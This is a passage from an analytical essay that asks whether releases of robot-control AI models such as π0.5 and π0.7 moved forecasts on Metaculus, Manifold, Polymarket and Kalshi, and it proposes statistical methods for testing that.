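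If so, the calculation should exclude dates that had already passed. Assuming the probability is spread evenly between the published points, about 31% of the December 2024 forecast fell on past dates. The median of the remaining 69% is late November 2028. The same calculation for October 2025 gives late December 2028. On this reading, the crowd's true median was around two years later than the published one and barely moved during the year Gemini Robotics and π0.5 were released.

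AI experts had previously predicted robot dexterity too early. The survey results in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* give 2026 for a machine that can assemble any Lego set. They give mid-2021 for one that folds laundry as well as the best humans, but RT-2 still couldn't fold a towel in 2023.

Manifold's *When will a humanoid robot be able to unbox a 5,000+ piece* involves a much harder Lego test. A humanoid must unbox a previously unreleased set, read the manual and finish the model in one continuous attempt without help. Because the set is unreleased, developers can't train on the exact build, whereas the model-kit requirement in the general-AI question doesn't prevent this.

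On March 25, 2026, the page gave a date of June 24, 2034. But traders put a 45% probability on dates through 2028 and 57% on dates through 2029, so the median was around the middle of 2029. The 2034 date is presumably an average, made five years later than the median by a small chance of very late dates. The market had only four traders, so neither date is strong evidence.

Manifold's *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?* had 55 traders and stood at 40% on November 4, 2025. For the market to resolve YES, robots on sale must be able to open most IKEA packages meant for one person to build, and assemble the furniture using the printed instructions as a guide. A robot trained specifically for this job counts, even if it doesn't need the instructions. The title says "before 2030", but in ambiguous cases the market will resolve based on what robots can do in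 December 2030, almost a year later.

Three weeks after that copy, Manifold's household-robot market stood at 53%. Together, the prices imply that a robot that reliably does at least five chores in ordinary homes is more likely than one that can assemble a bookcase. That is possible, since the household robot doesn't have to be on sale, but the two markets may just have attracted different traders.

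Of these questions, the one about building a computer involves work most like assembling the Ferrari model kit. On June 13, 2026, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 13, 2030. A computer has far fewer parts than the kit, and they are standardized, but fitting them still takes millimetre precision.

A week later, the general-AI median was February 2033. If forecasters on the computer-assembly question are right, robots on general sale will be doing fairly fine assembly two and a half years before the first general AI system. That would suggest that the requirement to assemble a model Ferrari isn't the main reason the general-AI date is later, or that the Ferrari kit is much harder to assemble than a computer. This argument is fragile, because about four new forecasts could move the computer-assembly median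 substantially.

All of these assembly forecasts predate autumn 2026, when benchmark results on precision tasks jumped after a flat year. Playground found that nine of the ten highest-ranked systems on November 23 had come out in the previous three months, so the forecasters could not have taken those systems into account.

### The Epoch AI Robotics Series

The small-house forecast is more recent. As of December 5, 2026, it was August 2032, two years after the computer median. That gap is weak evidence of which job is harder, because only the house forecasters could have seen the autumn results.

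The house question is probably part of the Epoch AI Robotics Series, a set of Metaculus questions named after Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. Epoch AI also published Denain and Rivière's work on how fast factories could produce humanoids, quadrupeds, robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones.

No dated copy lists the members of the series, so the best evidence is the order of questions on exmateriae's profile, which seems to run from newest to oldest. An announcement of the series appears there with one robot question directly above it and seven directly below. These eight are the likely members, with their forecasts on December 5, 2026:

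| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions met for wide use of robots in US homes before 2033 | 3.77 | 18 |
| Robotics companies reaching a $100 billion valuation before 2032 | 4.49 | 15 |
| Most drone deliveries in any year before 2031 | 500 million | 12 |
| Chinese share of high-precision reducers (gearboxes for robot joints) by the end of 2030 | 67.3% | 11 |
| Robots able to build a small house | Aug 2032 | 16 |
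| A $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031 | 80% | 31 |
| A million unmanned ground vehicles deployed by Russian or Ukrainian forces in one year before 2031 | 25.1% | 53 |
| 5,000 four-legged robots deployed by one country's forces in a conflict zone before 2031 | 50% | 85 |

The computer question may be a ninth member. Its title ends with "on their own", as the house question's does, but it isn't among the questions near the announcement.

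Most of the series is about factories, money and war, so a new robot model would bear directly on only the house and household questions, which each have fewer than 20 forecasters. Forecasts like these can also move quickly. In the week before the page was copied, the forecast for a $500 billion project changed by nine points and the one for four-legged robots by six.

### Diapers and lifelike humanoids

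In June 2024, Metaculus opened a question on when the public will be able to buy a robot that can reliably and safely change an infant's diaper unassisted. On both October 8 and December 22, 2024, the median forecast was June 11, 2040, with quartiles of May 2033 and December 2060. By October 24, 2025, the median was July 2041.

The 13-month slip is close to what elapsed time alone would cause if forecasters assumed a constant yearly chance. It could also be largely due to one new forecaster. The number of forecasters rose from 17 to 18, and if the newcomer's forecast was the latest, it carried about 14% of the total weight.

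Better control models may not matter much for this question. Babies wriggle, unlike laundry, and a company that sells a diaper-changing robot has to accept the risk of hurting one. A forecaster could be very impressed by π0.5 and still keep a forecast in the 2040s.

Metaculus' *When will a humanoid robot be created that the general public judges* (2023) is about a robot that people can't tell apart from a human. It opened in April 2023, three months before RT-2, but the earliest dated forecast is from December 27, 2024. The median was then February 2050, with quartiles of January 2037 and June 2073 and a 13.2% chance of a date after 2100. These figures were the same on March 12, 2025. The Metaculus page showed August 2056 on both September 5 and November 3, 2025.

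The median slipped by six and a half years in six months, and elapsed time accounts for only about half a year of that. But the crowd's probability of such a robot by early 2050 fell just from 50% to perhaps 43%, because the curve is very flat. The old upper quartile was 23 years after the old median, so six and a half years in that range covers about 7 percentage points. About eight new forecasts could have caused that drop.

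A lifelike humanoid needs convincing skin, a face and a voice, so a model that makes robots better at handling objects should affect this forecast only weakly. The forecast still slipped in the same half-year as the general-AI median and the household-robot price forecast, so some of the pessimism of 2025 may have had little to do with the robot models.

### A robot for under $20,000

The largest rise is in the Metaculus forecast on whether a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will be commercially available for less than $20,000 before 2030.

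A list beside Metaculus' *Will Tesla Bots be available to US consumers* (2024) gives 41.9% from 70 forecasters on October 20, 2025. Metaculus lists from later that month give 45%, from 71 forecasters on October 22 and 72 on October 24. These lists can be out of date, since one copy from November 17 still shows 70 forecasters while another from the same day shows 72. The October Lego value comes from the same kind of list, so it could also be some weeks old.

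By July 21, 2026, the forecast had risen from 45% to 74%. If the yearly chance had stayed constant, the passage of time would have lowered the forecast to 39%, so forecasters' views shifted by about 35 points. The implied yearly chance rose from 13% to 32%.

Better robot models are one possible reason, since π\*0.6 and π0.7 both came out in those months. But a YES also depends on the price:

chance of YES = chance of a general-purpose robot under $20,000 × chance that such a robot can learn from video

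The product of the two chances was 45% in October and 74% in July. If forecasters changed their minds only about the price, they must have put the chance of learning from video at 74% or more all along, and the chance of a suitably cheap robot at no more than 61% in October. If they changed their minds only about learning, the same limits apply with the two chances swapped. Both explanations are possible, and the forecast alone can't show which is right.

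Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026) reports that the bank began the year expecting Chinese companies to ship 14,000 humanoids in 2026, then doubled that figure, and in June raised it to 50,000 because commercial use was spreading faster than it had expected. Larger production runs usually make each robot cheaper. Forecasters on the question also listed Chinese mass manufacturing and falling humanoid prices, along with progress in learning, as reasons for a higher probability. 1X's NEO, at $20,000, misses the price limit by one dollar, so even a small cut would bring it under.

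Some of this was already predictable in October 2025, when the Metaculus crowd gave a 95% chance that China would be able to mass-produce humanoids by the end of the year. That weakens the case that price explains everything. But the robot models don't fit the wording very well either. Their developers mostly teach them new tasks with recordings of people steering the robot, which is different from showing a robot a video of someone doing the job. Price and control also affect each other, because more capable robots sell better, and companies then build them more cheaply. An even split between the two causes seems as reasonable as any other.

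At least 40 of the 112 forecasters in July had joined since October, which makes the rise even harder to interpret. If their forecasts were the 40 newest, they would carry about 90% of the total weight, and the rise could mostly reflect newcomers who were more optimistic from the start.

### Tesla's Optimus

In autumn 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected Tesla's robots to be available to US consumers by May 23, 2029, with quartiles of July 2027 and June 2033. The question drew 161 forecasters, but the record includes only one value for it. Metaculus forecasters also gave Tesla an 18% chance of being able to mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027, compared with 95% for China by a much earlier deadline.

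Polymarket and Kalshi both have markets on whether Tesla will put Optimus on sale in 2026. Under the rules of Polymarket's *Will Tesla release Optimus by...?*, the public must be able to buy a humanoid through an official Tesla sales channel, in any region. A paid preorder or deposit is enough, but robots working in Tesla's own factories and waiting lists that take no money don't count. Tesla could therefore settle the market by accepting deposits online, even if the robot can't do a chore such as folding a towel.

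The Polymarket price for a Tesla Optimus release by the end of 2026 was 16% on May 13, reached 33% in late July and fell to 9% by August 24, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk's Tesla Has 'Massive Advantage' Before Selling Optimus in the Market* (2026). Elapsed time explains only about five points of that fall. The market was very small, at least in June, when Struct's *Will Tesla release Optimus by December 31 2026* showed about $6,000 of total trading and $1,455 of liquidity. A few hundred dollars may have been enough to move the price a long way.

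Kalshi's market has attracted more money. The contract's page on the wallet app Solflare, *Tesla Optimus released this year?*, showed 20% on February 27, 2026, and 17% on June 8. Elapsed time alone would have lowered the price to about 14%, so traders had become slightly more hopeful. The rule refers to Optimus "or another humanoid robot" on sale to the general public. Read literally, that could include NEO, which customers could already order. Traders evidently assume that the robot has to be Tesla's, since Tesla is the source used to determine the outcome.

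Preorders also count as a release on Kalshi, according to Octagon AI's *Tesla Optimus released this year?* (2026), a machine-written summary of the market. On June 11, it reported about $307,000 in total trading, but only $81 in the previous 24 hours. The last trade was at 16 cents, while the highest bid was 17 cents and the lowest ask was 20 cents. The midpoint of the bid and ask, 18.5%, is a better guide to traders' views that day than the last trade.

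The sharpest moves on Kalshi came in January 2026, when no major robot model was released. Octagon AI reports that the price fell from 24% to 14% on January 22, after Elon Musk said that a wide public release wouldn't happen until late 2027. On January 24 it jumped from 16% to 32%. Octagon attributes the jump to Tesla's production plans, but this explanation is doubtful because some of the details it cites come from an earnings call on January 28.

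Musk's latest estimate for large-scale production of Optimus is around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (December 4, 2026). A public sale in the last weeks of 2026 looks unlikely on that schedule, but a page that takes deposits would still be enough for a YES resolution.

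## Whether the releases caused the changes

The dated copies can't show that any robot model changed a forecast. The most direct evidence of a link is that some forecasters gave robot models as a reason for optimism.

### The reasons forecasters gave

Metaculus users can attach key factors to a question. These are short reasons or news items, each labelled with the direction it should push the forecast, and other users vote on how much they matter. On June 13, 2026, Metaculus listed four on the question about robots that can build a personal computer. Three favoured an earlier date: Physical Intelligence's π0.7 (in an item dated April 16), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 (April 22) and standardized computer parts. The fourth, the difficulty of handling several parts with millimetre precision, favoured a later date.

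This question ties robot models to a forecast more closely than any other in the record. But it has only one dated forecast, so there is no way to tell whether its 19 forecasters changed their dates after April.

On July 21, 2026, Metaculus listed 14 key factors for the under-$20,000 question, where the forecast rose from 45% to 74%. One was π0.7, three more were about progress in robot learning, and four were about Chinese industry or low prices. Only one factor counted against a YES, which was that robots still need people to steer them by remote control when they learn complex tasks. But the 13 factors labelled as raising the probability include "Actuator reliability and safety certification delays adoption", which sounds like a reason to lower it, so the labels may not be very reliable.

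The key factors visible on the general-AI question in February 2026 were about AI agents, funding, regulation and Taiwan, not robots, although π\*0.6 had come out three months earlier. Robots probably weren't foremost in those forecasters' minds, but a missing factor is weak evidence of what forecasters considered. Metaculus's diaper question had no key factors in October 2025, 16 months after it opened, though its forecasters presumably had reasons for their predictions.

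The votes don't measure changes of mind either. According to Metaculus's FAQ, they count towards a weekly ranking of comments, with a vote for low impact worth 2, moderate 3 and high 5. Each factor's score is the average, so a single "high" vote gives a higher score (5) than ten votes split evenly between high and moderate (4). The ranking also counts "change my mind" votes on comments, and a tally of those on comments about robot models would be more informative.

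Traders in Manifold's household-robot market argued about the evidence at more length. In autumn 2025, one of them linked to the release of Figure 03, a humanoid from the company Figure, and wrote that it had almost all the required laundry skills. Others replied that Figure could have set up the tasks, trained the robot specifically for them and filmed several takes. One of them argued that a polished video showed little about whether the robot could do the laundry reliably in a real home. The trader who posted the link seems to have bought 5 mana of YES, according to Manifold's November copy. In a pool the size of July's, that would have raised the price by about 0.02 points.

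An earlier announcement attracted a larger bet. In August 2024, someone who had apparently just bought 1,000 mana of YES posted a link to Figure's second humanoid and commented that a household robot didn't look far away. The price stayed near 50% at first but rose in the following months. In Manifold's January 2025 copy, a trader asked what had changed since August and had received no reply by December.

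π0 came out during that rise, but the comments in the January, November and December copies never mention it. They don't name RT-2, Gemini Robotics or π0.5 either. Traders mostly discussed companies and their humanoids, and one cited OpenAI's language model o1-preview, which came out in September 2024, as an example of impressive AI that costs too much to use.

They also disagreed about whether better control models would help. One trader thought software was the only bottleneck, since a person steering a robot by remote control can already do nearly all of the chores. Another thought the main problems were dirty sensors and worn cables and grippers, and that nobody had yet built a home device with even two or three motors in series that was as reliable as an appliance. A new VLA would do little to solve those hardware problems, so if many traders hold the second view, even a major release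 might barely move the price.

By December 2025, the market had fallen by 18 points since January, and someone was asking why it hadn't gone up over the past year. In Manifold's copy from that month, a trader replied that "timelines have extended in general". This trader saw the robot forecast as part of a wider change in expectations about AI.

Comments like these show that somebody noticed a release and whether they thought it made the outcome more or less likely, but not what the forecast would have been without it. People can also easily find a reason after they have changed their minds. Commenters are a small share of the 640 traders, and some couldn't fully act on their views. One had run out of mana to bet, and another would have bought YES up to 70% with unlimited funds.

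### Event windows

An event window is a short, fixed period around an event, such as from one day before a release to one week after. Researchers compare the forecasts at the start and end of the window. If the window is short enough, not much else has time to happen.

The household-robot market has no copies between January 17 and July 12, 2025. Three robot models came out in those 176 days, so the 15-point fall can't be divided among them. Even with a single release, the gap would be too long. Suppose ordinary news and chance trades move a price by half a point on a typical day, independently from one day to the next. Over n days, the typical movement is:

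0.5 × √n

That comes to 1.3 points over a week and 6.6 points over 176 days. If π0.5 had caused a three-point jump, it would have stood out in a one-week window but been indistinguishable from the other movements by July.

A window can also be too short, because people on Metaculus need time to come back and update. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* found that, across about 1,000 yes/no questions, a forecast that rose one day tended to fall the next, especially on questions with few predictions. A forecast recorded one day after a release might therefore include a jump that is about to reverse. One or two weeks seems sensible for Metaculus, while two days may be enough for a busy market.

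Even daily prices may not be enough to show whether a release changed forecasts, because large standing offers can keep the price from moving after good or bad news. At some point in 2025, for example, a trader in the household market offered to buy 5,000 mana of NO at 55%.

A forecast should also respond only to the part of a release that people didn't expect. Suppose traders would put the chance of a household robot at 55% if a model as good as π0.7 appears this spring, and at 35% if it doesn't. If they think such a model is 80% likely, the price before the release should be:

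0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 35% = 51%

When the model comes out, the price rises by only 4 points, although the model makes a 20-point difference to the probability of the outcome. A model that is less impressive than people expected could even make a forecast more pessimistic. Gemini Robotics and π0.5 might have contributed to the 2025 slips in this way, but no trader gave that reason in the comments.

### Rival events

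Other news about AI came out in the same months as the robot models. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a language model that was much better at mathematics and coding than earlier ones. Over the next two months, the median forecast date for general AI moved 21 months earlier, and o3 is a much more likely cause of that change than Helix.

GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, and many users found it disappointing. The August copy of the general-AI question is from two days later, so GPT-5 probably explains little of the slip up to that point. It is more likely to explain the further 11-month slip between then and October 30, but Gemini Robotics 1.5 also came out in that period.

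Published arguments about AI timelines could also have moved forecasts. In March 2025, the month of Gemini Robotics, the writer Benjamin Todd published an essay arguing for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, followed in April, the month of π0.5. Both pointed towards early dates, so they may have partly hidden a larger shift towards later ones. Several well-known forecasters then moved their own dates later during 2025, and platform users who follow them may have done the same.

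In 2026, by contrast, AI progressed faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected too little. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a skilled human three hours, with an 80% success rate. It reached that level in April, the month π0.7 was released. On FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

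These results gave forecasters plenty of reason to choose an earlier date for general AI, regardless of progress in robotics. Language models are therefore a strong rival explanation for the drop in the general-AI median in the second half of 2026. They explain less of the rise on the under-$20,000 question, where hardware prices matter more.

| Period | Robot models | Rival events |
|---|---|---|
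| September to December 2024 | π0 | o1-preview, o3 |
| February to August 2025 | Helix, Gemini Robotics, π0.5 | Todd's first essay, *AI 2027*, GPT-5, new forecasting tool on Metaculus |
| April to October 2026 | π0.7, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | Three-hour tasks, 94% on FrontierMath |

One change to the platform itself came on March 17, 2025, when Metaculus announced that users could enter forecasts for dates and numbers with the keyboard. Typing figures may produce different curves from dragging sliders, but there's no obvious reason it would make the forecast dates later.

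The mix of forecasters was also changing. *The state of Metaculus*, from early 2025, reports that thousands of Brazilians joined the site within a few days, around the time of its first Portuguese-language tournament. Few of them can have forecast on the general-AI question, which gained only 62 forecasters between December 22 and February 22. But if those 62 had made the most recent forecasts, they would have carried about 56% of the total weight.

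A release can also change the community prediction by attracting new forecasters. If a video of π0.7 draws robot enthusiasts to a question and their forecasts raise the community prediction, the release has caused the rise without persuading anyone who was already forecasting. A good study would report the effect of new forecasters separately from the effect of existing forecasters changing their minds.

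### Do the forecasts move too much?

Another approach is to check whether a forecast moves more than what people are learning justifies. Rational forecasters should become more certain, on average, as they take in news. A forecaster whose estimate swings between 30% and 70% for months without getting closer to an answer is probably reacting to noise.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a test. For a series of probabilities p, they define:

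movement = the sum of (new p − previous p)²

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

A forecast's uncertainty is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

To see why, take one step from p to a new probability q. If rational forecasters expected to move up, they would have moved already, so the average of q must equal p. It follows that:

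average of (q − p)² = average of q² − p²

p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q) = average of q² − p²

The first line is the expected movement and the second is the expected fall in uncertainty. They are equal at every step, so they are also equal over a longer period.

In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, someone watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance of two heads. The estimate starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, and the total movement is 5/16 either way. If the first toss is tails, the estimate drops to 0% and stays there, and the movement is 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

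The four prices from the household-robot market give these results:

| Step | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% to 52% | 0.0225 | −0.0285 | 0.0510 |
| 52% to 53% | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | −0.0004 |
| 53% to 49% | 0.0016 | −0.0008 | 0.0024 |
| Total | 0.024 | −0.029 | 0.053 |

Uncertainty rose from 0.221 to 0.250, so traders changed their minds and ended up less sure than before. This is weak evidence that they had been too excited in January, because nearly all of the difference comes from one step, a 15-point fall from 67%, and mostly reflects the direction of that move. If the price had risen by 15 points instead, to 82%, the difference for that step would have been −0.051. A rational trader at 67% who thought both moves equally likely would expect a difference of zero.

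A single series would have to move far more than this to rule out rational forecasting. For a series that starts at 67%, Augenblick and Rabin's formula gives a limit on movement of about 2.5, which a rational forecaster would exceed at most 5% of the time. The household market moved about a hundredth of that. For many pooled series, the suggested minimum is a total movement of 3, which would take about 124 series like this one.

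The test also works poorly on the household market because that market's price has been so close to 50%. When the price is exactly 50%, the movement in the next step always equals the fall in uncertainty, whatever the new price is, so the test can't detect a mistake.

The movement also depends on the missing prices. If the price went from 67% to 60% to 52% in the first half of 2025, the movement was 0.011. If it fell to 52%, recovered to 60% and fell to 52% again, the movement was 0.035. Gaps reduce the amount of evidence but don't bias the test, because a forecaster whose views are recorded only occasionally looks just like one who gets the news in batches.

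Researchers can test date forecasts by converting them to the probability that the event happens before a fixed deadline. With an expected value, such as an average date, they can't judge whether even a large swing is irrational unless they also know how uncertain the forecaster is. If the probability is spread evenly between the published points, in February 2025 the general-AI crowd gave about a 48% chance of the event happening before 2030, and in August about 36%. Researchers could run the test on a full history of such figures.

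Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. On Betfair, a large betting exchange, movement and the fall in uncertainty were about equal for sports events after the researchers removed very rapid price changes. The forecast on a robot question with 19 forecasters may move more like those individuals' forecasts than like Betfair's prices.

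Even a clear result wouldn't show what moved the forecasts. To find out, researchers would have to compare the periods around releases with other periods. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A promotional video might therefore move a forecast too much and a real breakthrough too little, so the size of the reaction is a poor guide to the importance of the release.

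### A study that could settle it

The platforms already hold most of the data. Metaculus (2023) opened an interface that lets researchers download combined forecasts on more than 7,000 questions. With an access token, they can request the full history of each question's community prediction, according to Metaculus documentation from April 2026. For Manifold, the documentation of the manifoldbot software library describes how to retrieve the bets on any market, which would be enough to rebuild that market's price history.

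Before looking at any forecasts, researchers should write down the release dates, the length of the window around each release, and the questions each release ought to affect. RT-2, for example, should affect questions about following instructions more than questions about assembly, and π0.5 should most affect questions about household robots. If forecasts moved on the expected questions but not on the others, that would be much better evidence that the releases caused the changes than a general rise would be.

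They should also decide in advance how large a change has to be to count as a surprise. The Manifold market *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* uses a tripling of the odds, p/(1 − p), within two months. A forecast that starts at 45% would have to reach 71%. The forecast on the under-$20,000 question passed 71%, but the two copies are nine months apart, so the rise may have taken more than two months.

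Each robot question then needs a matched question about AI without robots, with a similar probability and the same deadline:

effect = change in the robot forecast − change in the matched forecast

If the household market rises by 6 points in the week after a release and the matched market rises by 4, the robot-specific effect is 2 points. Matching removes most of the drift due to elapsed time, along with the influence of general AI news and site-wide changes. It works less well for language models that also control robots, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, because their release would move both forecasts, and subtracting one change from the other would hide part of the effect.

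Placebo dates show how much the same measure changes when nothing relevant happens. The researchers could pick 200 windows without a robot release and count how many show a larger effect than the window around, say, π0. If fewer than 10 do, the change is unusual at the 5% level. With nine releases, though, there is a 37% chance that at least one will pass by luck, if the windows are independent:

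1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37

The average effect across all nine releases is a better test. If chance typically moves the forecast by 3 points per window, it moves the average of nine by about 1 point. The study could then detect an average effect of 3 points, but not 1 point. There would be fewer than nine separate windows, since the items about π0.7 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 are dated only six days apart.

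A study should keep questions that have already resolved in its sample. Otherwise it would include only events that haven't happened yet, and forecasts for those tend to become more pessimistic over time. On Manifold, researchers could also recalculate the effect using only people who had traded before the release, to separate changes of mind from the effect of new traders.

*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) seems to be the closest existing work. It applied the Augenblick–Rabin test to 5,335 Metaculus questions, 199 of them about AI. On the AI questions, the average movement was 0.0219 and the average fall in uncertainty was 0.0144, so forecasts moved about 50% more than they should have. Grilo concluded that this was compatible with rational updating because the average p-value was 0.41.

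That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because Grilo tested each question separately and then averaged the p-values, and a single question rarely moves enough to show anything. The AI questions' combined movement was about 4.4, above the suggested minimum of 3, so a pooled test would have been possible. The sample also mixes probabilities with forecasts of dates and numbers, for which the test needs extra information. The data are from March 2023, four months before RT-2, so they can't show how forecasters responded to any of the robot models.

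Economists have made more progress on this kind of question. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) examines how inflation forecasts on prediction markets respond to economic news, and its appendix lists several related studies of Kalshi and Polymarket. Economists' task is easier because governments publish inflation figures on a fixed schedule, and there is usually a clear forecast to compare them with. Robot companies release models whenever they are ready, and their employees know about a release in advance and could trade on it. A study of robot models should therefore probably start measuring forecasts several days before the announcement.
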